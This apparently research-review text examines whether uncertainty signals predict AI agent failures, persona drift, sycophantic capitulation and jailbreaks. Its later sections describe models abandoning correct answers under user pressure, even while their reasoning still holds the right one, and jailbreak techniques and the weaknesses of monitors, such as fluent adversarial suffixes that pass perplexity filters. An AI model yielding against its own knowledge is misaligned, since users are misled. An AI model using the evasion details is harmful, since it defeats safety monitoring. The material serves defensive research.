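Li, Yu and colleagues think that agents often abandon one line of search for another, which they call path switching, and that confidence in an abandoned search has little to do with the final answer. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a stated confidence of 70%. Over the next three searches, it changed direction twice and its confidence fell to 55%. It then found Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. An alarm based on falling confidence would have interrupted a run that was about to succeed.

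An automatic search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found switches in approach in 87% of runs on the English web questions, with an average of 8.5 per run. For one model on these questions, confidence just before the last switch had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57, depending on question difficulty. Five steps after the switch, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.82.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The point five steps after the last switch is also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. On the expert questions, the search found switches in only 37% of runs, yet early prediction was weak there too. A live monitor also couldn't wait for the last switch, because it couldn't know which switch was the last until the run ended.

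The same pattern appeared with two other wordings of the confidence question, though only one model was tested with them. The main experiment asked the models to rate whether the current step would produce useful information, while the other two wordings asked whether the final answer would be right.

Early prediction was better in coding. On TerminalBench, where agents run commands on a computer, stated confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models, and switches were less common. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because commands, unlike web searches, leave lasting changes such as edited files, so an early mistake limits what the agent can do later.

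### Conversations without a final answer

A conversation is more like coding than like web research in that Wren's replies stay in the history, as edited files do, and later replies can build on them. Once Wren has written about "our garden", it may be more likely to do so again, so warning signs might last long enough to be useful.

But the customer can change the subject at any time, and a model's position on the Assistant Axis mostly follows the latest message. High uncertainty at turn 19 may mean little if the next ten messages are about something else. The change of subject would break the link between early uncertainty and the outcome, much as path switching does, but here the customer makes the switch, and nothing inside the model could reliably predict it.

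The AUROC of 0.85 has no clear equivalent in chat. A research agent finishes with an answer and can rate how likely that answer is to be correct. Li, Yu and colleagues found that, with a similar number of steps, retrying runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening partway through. Wren's conversation has no final answer to rate, and the customer can't go back to turn 1. The operator could ask Wren after every turn how well it is keeping to its persona, but this would mostly detect drift that had already happened.

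### Does confidence follow information or turns?

In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic study of how confidence changes over a conversation. They distinguish confidence, which concerns one answer, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread of possible answers. In their tests, a model received a new hint each turn, for example about a secret city, and guessed after each one. A good measure of confidence should match the model's accuracy at each turn and rise as the hints accumulate.

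Most measures did badly on at least one of these. When Llama 3.1 70B guessed cities, it was right 19% of the time on average, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 66 percentage points. The share of sampled answers that agreed with the model's guess, a measure closely related to semantic entropy, hardly rose as the hints came in (Kendall's tau was 0.03). Zhang and colleagues did better with a new measure. They asked the model whether the hints so far were sufficient to establish its answer, and took the probability of "true" as the confidence. This had a tau of 0.82 and differed from accuracy by only 5 points.

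They also tested whether confidence would rise merely because another turn had passed, by replacing a real hint with an empty exchange such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." The table shows the average percentage confidence in the city game.

| Model and question | Before | After an empty exchange | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: is the answer true? | 74 | 85 | 83 |
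| Llama 3.1 70B: are the hints sufficient? | 14 | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B: are the hints sufficient? | 65 | 53 | 52 |

The smaller Llama model became more confident whether or not it learned anything. The question about sufficient hints worked as intended in the larger Llama model, but in Qwen, confidence fell even after a real hint. Researchers could test an entropy monitor for Wren similarly by adding a turn in which the customer only writes "Thanks, that's helpful". If entropy jumped, the monitor would partly be responding to the number of turns. Khalid and colleagues did not include such a control.

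Zhang and colleagues' models were about as accurate when they received hints over many turns as when they received a summary in one message, with an average difference of less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't drop because their tasks need less complicated arithmetic than Laban and colleagues' did. Another likely reason is that the history contained only hints, so the models had no wrong guesses of their own to build on.

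In a game of twenty questions, the larger Llama model's confidence that the hints were sufficient fell from 35% to 15% when it read a summary instead of the conversation. ERGO's resets also replace a conversation with a summary, so uncertainty values from before and after a reset may not be comparable, even if the model is just as likely to be right.

### Errors spread over many steps

A monitor can't calculate the risk for a whole conversation just by multiplying the probabilities for each turn, even if those probabilities are exact. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove this with a run of two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0% if one succeeds only when the other fails. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases.

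The chance that a long conversation stays in persona can depend heavily on whether breaks are independent. If each of Wren's 40 replies has a 1% chance of breaking the persona, the chance of getting through all 40 is 67% if the breaks are independent, 99% if they all fall in the same 1% of conversations, and 60% if no conversation has more than one. In persona drift, one slip makes the next more likely, so breaks probably cluster, and multiplying the per-reply chances as if they were independent would overstate how many conversations go wrong.

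Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with the number of steps taken as predictors of success. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent had up to 50 steps to complete a chore. The step count predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.76 for one model and 0.77 for another. Stated confidence reached only 0.53 for the first model and 0.29 for the second, which means the second model was more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

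The step count had an advantage because successful runs stopped early, so most of the agents that reached step 40 were struggling. Conversations with Wren don't end as soon as they go well, so turn number may be a weaker predictor there. In short question-answering runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step count did no better than guessing, and stated confidence did better than the step count. Each use therefore needs its own test of whether confidence improves predictions based on the step count.

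In the ALFWorld runs, an alarm based on confidence would probably also have missed the first error, when a warning could have helped most. In runs with at least one error, the first came on average 35% of the way through for one model and 20% for the other. At that step, both models' average confidence in their action was about 0.85. The agent later recovered in about 60% of these runs, but at most one in ten succeeded, because the agent had used too many steps.

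Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, tried to recover the information that a single step lacks. In failed runs, they found that the riskiest steps were spread throughout and often repeated earlier actions. Their method links each step to earlier ones that it repeats, continues or responds to, and passes uncertainty along the links:

risk of a step = its own uncertainty + uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

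High uncertainty at an early step therefore still counts when uncertainty at the current step is low. Across three sets of agent tasks, the method raised the average AUROC over complete runs from 0.81 with entropy alone to 0.86 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.49 to 0.58 for GPT-OSS 120B. The choice of model affected AUROC far more than the choice of method.

The links were most useful where entropy was low. In the lowest-entropy runs of another model, MiniMax M2.7, entropy was no better than guessing, but the linked score had an AUROC of about 0.85. Some of this gain may come from the repetition rather than uncertainty, since an agent that keeps repeating an action is probably stuck.

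*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure without using uncertainty. It reduces each run to a sequence of action types, such as search, edit and execute, and learns which sequences tend to come before failure. The best AUROC on new runs was 0.94, and the monitor could also rank failing coding runs as riskier than successful ones before the runs had finished. Wren's replies aren't already sorted into types like these, so someone would have to define the types before using this method.

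### Where uncertainty helped

Khalid and colleagues used uncertainty for a different purpose than Li, Yu and colleagues did, so their results can both be right. ERGO uses it to decide when to reset, and the timing only has to be reasonable, because a reset usually helps and a poorly timed one does little harm. Uncertainty can predict failure halfway through a run only if it carries information about steps the agent hasn't taken. It predicted failure better in coding, where early actions constrain later ones, than in web research, where the agent can start again.

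How much harm a false alarm about persona drift does depends on the response. A hidden two-sentence reminder of Wren's role would do little harm, so even a weak signal might be good enough to time it. But a fixed schedule might work just as well, as it did in Leins and colleagues' tests. Restarting the conversation just after a customer has mentioned her father's death would need a much more reliable alarm, with a threshold that reflects the harm a mistake would do.

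Failed runs had higher entropy in some models and lower entropy in others, so the direction of the signal also needs to be checked for each model. Otherwise, an operator who moved Wren to a new model could end up with an alarm that goes off mainly in conversations that are going well.

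## Does uncertainty predict giving in to the user?

Models give in more often on questions they were already unsure about, but many of the answers they abandon are ones they had given every time. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They measured entropy before the user objects, so their results are about predicting capitulation, not detecting it.

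### Entropy before the push

Guo and colleagues' method, MUSE, has two steps. They first ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times at a temperature of 1 and calculate the entropy of its choices. This works like discrete semantic entropy, except that the answer options take the place of the groups. They sampled 100 answers per question from six open-weight models and 50 from GPT-5.4.

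The software then pressures the model to change its answer. Each question originally had ten options, but the model sees only the correct answer and three random wrong ones, and chooses one. The user then suggests another wrong option and asks the model to decide between that and its first choice. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the model moves to the new option.

The questions covered medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. On economics questions, models switched on average 10.1% of the time when they had been certain (zero entropy) and 37.6% when they had not. On diagnosis questions, the rates were 29.0% and 39.6%. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, where it switched in 7.0% of certain cases and 77.2% of uncertain ones. But GPT-5.4 switched almost as often on diagnoses it was certain of (16.6%) as on the others (18.1%),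 and Olmo 3.1 32B showed no real difference on business questions.

### A strong association and a weak alarm

On economics questions, Llama was eleven times as likely to switch when it had been uncertain, yet an alarm based on that uncertainty would miss about two-thirds of its switches. This follows from the published rates. Let *r*₀ be the switch rate for certain cases, *r*₁ the rate for uncertain cases and *r* the rate for all cases. If *q* is the share of cases that are uncertain, then

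*r* = (1 − *q*) · *r*₀ + *q* · *r*₁, so *q* = (*r* − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

and the share of all switches that come from uncertain cases is *q* · *r*₁ / *r*. Llama's overall rate was 9.9%, so *q* is 2.9/70.2, or 4.1%, and the share of switches is 4.1% × 77.2/9.9, or 32%.

In 1,000 such conversations, the alarm would go off in 41, and the model would switch in 32 of those. The model would also switch in 67 of the other 959. The alarm's precision is 77%, but its AUROC is only 0.66. Lowering the threshold can't help, because entropy is exactly 0 in all 959 conversations without an alarm, whether or not the model switched.

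The table gives the same calculation for all seven models on the economics questions. The published rates are rounded, so the shares of switches are accurate to within about three percentage points.

| Model | Switch rate when certain | Switch rate when uncertain | Uncertain cases | Share of switches an alarm would catch | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 29.1% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
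| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4% | 21.4% | 6% | 17% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0% | 60.6% | 7% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 4% | 32% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.5% | 40.9% | 23% | 47% | 17% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6% | 12.4% | 32% | 51% | 31% |

The alarm catches the most switches in models that are often uncertain, but it also produces many false positives in those models. It would be nearly useless for Gemma, which gave the same answer every time to about 97% of the questions.

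Suppose Wren says in ten out of ten samples that rhubarb leaves are poisonous, then withdraws the warning because a customer says her mother always cooked them. The earlier samples would not have distinguished this question from hundreds of others on which Wren would have kept the same answer.

### Is zero entropy the same as certainty?

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and switching at higher entropy "uncertainty-driven conformity". They argue that the two need different remedies, because the first is a fault of alignment training and the second reflects gaps in what the model has learned.

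One problem is that a finite sample can't establish certainty. If a model gives a different answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* samples all agree on its usual answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with complete agreement:

| Matching samples | Largest compatible chance of a different answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
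| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

Zero entropy across 100 samples means the model is close to certain. An operator who draws only ten samples would put many moderately uncertain questions in the "certain" group, so the alarm would miss even more cases.

The option that the user suggests is a bigger problem for the label, because it is a fifth option that the model didn't see when it first chose among four. If the software had held back a wrong answer that the model would have chosen from the original ten, switching to that answer would show a consistent mistake rather than a wish to please. This can't explain most of the switching, since any particular wrong option had only a one-in-nine chance of being held back. But when Guo and colleagues deliberately held back the wrong option that the model had chosen most often, switching at zero entropy increased.

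The user in the main experiment also only asks the model to consider an alternative and never disagrees with it, so "sycophancy" is a strong word for switching answers. Models generally switched more when the message said that the user, or an expert such as the attending physician, favoured the new option. For Mistral and Qwen on the economics questions, this increase appeared even at zero entropy. Because entropy is measured before the message, it can't include the effect of who favours the new option.

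### Firmness against pressure

A finer measure than sampling is the probability a model gives to each answer just before it writes one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* uses these probabilities to separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it:

gap = ln *p*(own answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after it

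The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers. If a model gives its own answer 88% and the suggestion 12%, the gap is 2.0 in log-odds. A push of 1.5 leaves the model favouring its own answer, but a push of 2.5 makes it favour the suggestion.

When the claim came in the same message as the question, the push varied fairly little between questions while the gap varied several-fold, so the gap largely determined which answers flipped. Measuring uncertainty beforehand should predict flips best in this case.

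Much of that protection disappeared once the model had answered and the user replied "I think the answer is X". The chat-trained versions of OLMo-2 changed all of the firmest fifth of their answers, and those of Mistral and Llama 3.1 changed nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 changed almost all its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Firmness gave more protection when the user only expressed doubt, without naming an alternative. These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering with a single letter, but they show that a precise measure of uncertainty can fail to predict whether a model gives in to the user, even if it predicts that model's answers well in another setting.

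Frontier models show the same mixture. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven of them on 240 short moral dilemmas, sampling 21 verdicts for each. They also replayed every conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the rate at which the verdict changed anyway. Guo and colleagues had no such control, so some of the switching they found in uncertain cases could have happened if the question had simply been repeated.

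Even with the control, a user's fairly confident disagreement had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on dilemmas where the model's own verdicts were split than on those where all 21 verdicts agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on ten closely balanced dilemmas and 17.5 points on unanimous ones. But unanimous dilemmas were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that yielded most to such disagreement.

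The wording of the pushback also matters, and its effect varies by model. How much a model yielded to an opposing opinion did not predict how much it yielded to a challenge without one (the rank correlation was about zero). GPT-5-mini moved by 38 points under a stated opinion but only 5 under a hedged challenge. An operator who tests Wren with "Are you sure?" would therefore learn little about how it handles "I'm fairly confident they're safe". *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) found that when older models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of their answers and an explicit contradiction changed 15% to 34%.

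A changed answer can also be an improvement. Huang and Zhang found that on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its wrong answers under pressure far more often than its right ones, because it often redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to change its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. An alarm that predicts only whether an answer will change would flag both models as failing.

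Fuller measurements of how a model responds without pressure can predict how far it gives in better than entropy alone. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then recorded the probabilities of its second verdict after the user made a neutral remark or no remark. These probabilities accounted for a median of 71% of the variation between moral questions in how far an opposing opinion moved the model, and 45% for factual questions. But the written verdicts were split evenly between opposite answers, so the models were often defending an answer they would not have given. The figures may not carry over to a chatbot defending its own answer.

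The list of vulnerable questions also changes between models. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of questions on which Tülu-3 70B gives in most. Their picks were right 90% of the time when they used an earlier version from the model's own final training, but only 50% of the time when they used a different model trained from the same base. Random picks would have been right 20% of the time. An operator who had identified the gardening questions on which Wren was likely to give in would have to identify them again after changing models.

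### Twenty-five turns of pressure

All these experiments measure uncertainty once and then push back on the model once, so they test whether a single value predicts a single response. Tracking an uncertainty trajectory would require repeated measurements over the course of an argument.

Models gradually give in during long arguments. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an AI plays a sincere but mistaken user who keeps disagreeing for up to 25 turns and adapts each objection to the model's last reply. One set of 100 conversations starts from a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another from a stereotype. A judge model scores each reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (asserts the false claim as its own view). The paper calls a score of 0 "collapse", but it is a form of capitulation.

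| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief figures include a few conversations, between 2% and 8% for these models, in which the first reply already lacked the correct fact.

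The risk of giving in does not rise from turn to turn, even though the cumulative total does. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to the false belief in 42 conversations by turn 5 and in 20 of the remaining 58 over the next five turns. Over the last five turns, it did so in only 2 of the remaining 28. The later turns probably include only the conversations in which the model was hardest to move, so an alarm that grew more sensitive with every turn would be most sensitive when the risk is lowest.

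Tang and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, but in their data even a visible weakening predicted capitulation poorly. They recorded an "erosion event" whenever the score stayed at 1 or below for two turns or dropped by at least 2 points from its recent best. Among the false-belief conversations in which the model never gave in, such an event occurred in all 26 of Claude Sonnet 5's and in 31 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 35. Treating these events as warnings would therefore give false-alarm rates of 100% and 89%. Length inflates these rates somewhat, because conversations in which the model never gives in run for the full 25 turns and so leave more chances for an event.

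The same alarm did better for GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes. It went off in all 20 conversations that failed and in 24 of the 80 that didn't. But the fall to 0 can itself count as an erosion event, so some of those 20 alarms may have come too late to predict the failure. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek still had the full score of 4 at turn 9 and gave in at turn 12.

An entropy monitor might detect a change that the judge's scores miss, but one of Tang and colleagues' checks is discouraging. DeepSeek gave in to the false belief in 91% to 93% of conversations at every temperature they tried from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0, random sampling can't explain the result. Giving in had become the model's most likely reply by that turn, so repeated samples might well show the same response.

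The user's message may predict giving in better than output uncertainty does. Replies weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain challenges. On false beliefs, the rate was highest, at 80%, after appeals to pity, in which the user says the exchange makes them feel stupid. The user chose each tactic in response to the conversation, so these rates don't isolate the tactic's effect.

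### Correct reasoning, wrong answer

A model can give in without losing track of the correct answer. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning that some models produce before they reply. The correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50% to 89% of the turns where these models gave in. DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

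*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* measures the same mismatch over eight rounds of pushback on questions with known answers. When Qwen3-32B first changed a correct answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still reached the correct answer in about half of cases. With its separate reasoning step switched off, any reasoning it wrote in the reply reached the correct answer in only 13% to 15% of cases. Reasoning also made the model less likely to give in overall. On one set of questions, it abandoned 12% of its correct answers with reasoning and 30% without.

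Average token entropy over the whole output could therefore be misleading, because most of the tokens belong to the reasoning, which hadn't changed.

The study also recorded token probabilities through repeated pushback, which few others have done. In replies with correct reasoning but a wrong answer, the correct letter was still the most likely one 84% of the time just before the model wrote its answer letter. Its average probability was 0.82. If all the remaining probability went to one wrong letter, the entropy at that point would be 0.47 nats, too little to show in an average over a long reply.

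A monitor would do better to check the single token that gives the answer letter. A letter with a probability of 0.18 has a surprise of 1.7 nats, and software could flag any reply whose written answer differs from the most likely one. The paper concludes that something between the token probabilities and the finished reply overrides the correct answer. Random sampling could explain part of the result, because a letter with an 18% probability will sometimes be chosen, and the analysis selects only replies that gave a wrong letter.

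Comparing the reasoning with the answer would also catch such cases. It would detect the model giving in only after the reply was written, but the operator could still hold the reply back. It would miss the half of first failures in which the reasoning had gone wrong too, and it requires access to the reasoning. Fixing the reply is harder than flagging it. When the researchers had the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning, the rewrite did harm in 56% of cases on one set of questions and helped in 13%. This was partly because the reasoning also mentioned the wrong answer the user had been promoting.

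Researchers could use these recordings to test directly whether uncertainty predicts a flip, by checking whether the leading answer's probability declines in the rounds before it. The recordings cover 1,400 questions over nine rounds each, and the paper announces the release of the probabilities but reports only averages for each kind of outcome. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) also measures confidence from the answer token, but only before and after a single piece of advice.

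### Confidence after persuasion

Even if a model's confidence is a good guide before an argument, it can become a bad one during it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, track this with a measure called ECE@T, the expected calibration error at turn *T*. They group the answers given at that turn by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

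ECE@T = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *n* is the total. Suppose that 60 answers have an average confidence of 90% and are right 70% of the time, while 40 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 50% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10, or 16 percentage points.

In these tests, the user replies to the model's answer with a persuasive message chosen at random from a fixed list. The table shows the error, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

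| Source of the confidence value | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the reply's tokens | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 19.8 | 28.1 |
| Confidence the model states | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| MTCal, a trained probe | 5.0 | 2.3 |

When confidence was measured by token probabilities, the model became overconfident after persuasion. Averaged over three sets of questions, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose. A monitor that flags only drops in confidence would miss all of these.

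Poorly calibrated confidence values can still provide a useful alarm. If persuasion raised every value by 20 points, their ranking of the conversations, and so the AUROC, would stay the same. But a fixed threshold would fail, because an alarm set to go off below 70% would go off less often as more answers became wrong. An operator would need different thresholds for ordinary turns and for turns that follow an objection.

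MTCal avoids this by learning from conversations that include persuasion. It is a small network that takes the model's hidden states as input and is trained to predict the accuracy of similar answers at the same turn. It stayed accurate on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on. But it needs access to the model's internals and many conversations with answers marked right or wrong. The test messages also used the same kind of persuasion as the training messages. And MTCal estimates whether the current answer is right, not whether the model will abandon it next turn.

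Zhang, Li and colleagues then used MTCal to make the model harder to talk round. Their method, ConfChat, scores each likely next token by a mix of its probability and MTCal's confidence:

*s*ₜ(*y*) = *λ* · *p*ₜ(*y*) + (1 − *λ*) · *c*ₜ(*y*)

where *p*ₜ(*y*) is the token's probability at turn *t*, *c*ₜ(*y*) is the confidence and *λ* sets the balance between them. After the first turn, ConfChat adds the scores that tokens received in the first answer, so the original answer keeps some influence however the argument goes.

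Accuracy stayed fairly stable over several rounds of persuasion. The method is slow because it estimates confidence for several candidates at every token. It also gives weight to the first answer whether or not it was right, which could make Wren slower to accept a customer's valid correction. But it acts on every reply without needing an alarm, so it doesn't depend on predicting which objection the model will give in to.

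## Does uncertainty reveal a jailbreak?

Jailbreak attempts often change a model's entropy, and detectors based on this change have caught most attacks in some tests. But the signal researchers have examined most closely fails when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. A search also found no study that tests entropy on attacks spread over several turns. Most of this research measures how well detectors identify harmful prompts, not how well they predict whether the model will comply. A detector can therefore score well by flagging requests the model would have refused anyway.

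### The first words of a reply

A jailbreak can raise a model's uncertainty as early as the first token of its reply. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a model usually had only one or two likely ways to begin its reply to an ordinary prompt. It had more after an attack, so the entropy of the first token was higher.

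One possible reason is that the attack leaves both refusal and compliance likely. Suppose Wren normally opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, for an entropy of about 0.10 nats. An attack that raises the chance of a compliant opening to 50% raises the entropy to 0.69, but one that raises the chance to 98% leaves the entropy at 0.10. If so, first-token entropy would be highest for attacks that only partly overcome the refusal, and it could miss the most effective ones.

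Candogan and colleagues' detector uses more than entropy. It feeds the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions, 250 numbers in all, to a classifier they trained on attacked and ordinary prompts. For the GPT models, whose API returned only the top five tokens, they used the first 25 positions instead.

| Model | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
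| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 0.04% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2% | 13.3% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are long out of date, the GPT-4 test included only 40 attacks, and many current APIs no longer return the probabilities that the method needs. The test was also fairly easy, because every attack had succeeded and the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and questions. Without any failed attacks, we can't tell from the results whether the detector recognises successful attacks or just unusual prompts.

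Wren would benefit from recording uncertainty separately for the opening of each reply, because an average over the whole reply would hide the change.

### A shift partway through the prompt

Later detectors work before the reply begins. As a model processes a prompt, it computes next-token probabilities at every position, so software can calculate entropy there too. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses this entropy to detect attacks in which a program adds an optimised passage to the end of a request.

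Older detectors look for such passages by measuring perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average surprise. This works on gibberish, but newer attack programs write fluent text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues noticed that the added text still tends to raise entropy for many tokens in a row. They suggest that high entropy helps the attacker because it leaves more plausible tokens to choose from.

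Their detector first finds the typical level and spread of entropy over the system prompt. It then expresses the entropy at each token of the user's message as *Z*ₜ, the number of typical spreads above that level, and keeps a running total called a CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"):

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

The total can't go below zero, so a long normal stretch doesn't build up credit that would hide a later rise. Here is an invented example with an alarm threshold of 3:

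| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| *W* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The alarm goes off at token 6, although no single value is above 1.1. The last zero was at token 2, so the detector estimates that the added passage began at token 3.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. On Llama 2 7B, the CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for perplexity over the whole prompt. About 80% of the CUSUM's alarms went off inside the added passage.

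However, they also observed that users' requests have much the same entropy as the system prompt, whether normal or malicious. A rise in entropy is therefore a sign that a program has tampered with the prompt, not that the request is harmful. The customer who asks Wren to play a retired chemist with no scruples writes ordinary English, so this detector would find little.

### Entropy trends inside the model

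In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal in harmful requests that doesn't depend on an optimised passage. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the hidden state at every token. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Nikolenko and colleagues used it to calculate entropy at every token of a prompt, at eight depths in each of three models.

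They then compared measures of the level of entropy over the prompt, such as its average, with measures of its trend from the first token to the last. The trend measures include Kendall's tau and a simpler one called monotonicity, the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama and Qwen but up for Gemma, so they estimated it for each model on separate data.

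The test paired each of three sets of harmful requests with each of two sets of ordinary harmless prompts, in equal numbers. The table gives the average AUROC over the six pairs. The middle layer is about 69% of the way through each model and performed best on average.

| Measure and layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, middle layer | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
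| Monotonicity, final layer | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.567 |
| Kendall's tau, middle layer | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Kendall's tau, final layer | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |

Both trend measures weaken at the final layer, though only slightly in Qwen. In Gemma they fall to about chance, so a monitor that read only the final probabilities would miss the signal in that model.

Average entropy was less dependable. On one pair of prompt sets, its AUROC at the middle layer was 0.889 for Qwen but only 0.669 for Llama and 0.617 for Gemma, while tau stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 for all three. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful information is mainly in the trend. But in their detailed tables, average entropy at the final layer reached 0.912 for Llama and 0.919 for Qwen, well above tau, though only 0.638 for Gemma. The figures in these tables may be too high, because none of the hundreds of values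 is below 0.5, which would be unlikely unless the better direction was chosen separately for each comparison.

As with research agents, an operator would have to check the direction of the signal for each model. If a monitor tuned on Llama were used on Gemma with falling entropy as the warning sign, monotonicity's AUROC would drop from 0.759 to about 0.24.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

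Nikolenko and colleagues then ran a control in which they replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with ones from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful requests. Examples include a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. Monotonicity's average AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma, all below the 0.5 expected from chance.

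They attribute the fall to overlap between the two kinds of prompt and conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether its meaning is harmful. The conclusion is convincing, but overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to 0.5. An AUROC of 0.348 means that, when a harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one, the harmless one gets the more suspicious score about 65% of the time. Against StrongREJECT, one of the three harmful sets, the figure was 91% for Llama and 88% for Qwen. The signal must be responding to something that the harmless look-alikes have more of than the harmful requests do.

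The explanation could be as simple as format. The look-alikes the paper quotes are all short, one-sentence commands, which might produce a different entropy trend from longer or chattier prompts. This is a guess, because Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with prompt length, wording and topic to future work. A conflict between the request and the model's safety training is an unlikely explanation, because the Llama and Gemma versions they used are base models, which have had no chat training.

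Detectors that use other internal signals have a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to recognise malicious prompts from a model's hidden states and found that the probes learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the control doesn't predict many false alarms in normal use, since most users ask routine questions. But the number of false alarms depends on what is routine for the business. Wren's customers might reasonably ask how to get rid of old weedkiller, which berries would kill a dog, or how much slug bait is dangerous to a child. These questions are routine for a gardening service, yet they resemble harmful requests about as closely as the medical-waste example does.

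The study is also further from early warning than the word "trajectory" suggests, because it tracks entropy from token to token within one prompt, not from turn to turn. It doesn't analyze replies or test whether any of the harmful prompts would have worked. At turn 12 of Wren's conversation, the method would score the wording of the customer's latest message, but it wouldn't show whether Wren had become less certain since turn 11 or was about to comply.

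### Semantic entropy and repeated refusals

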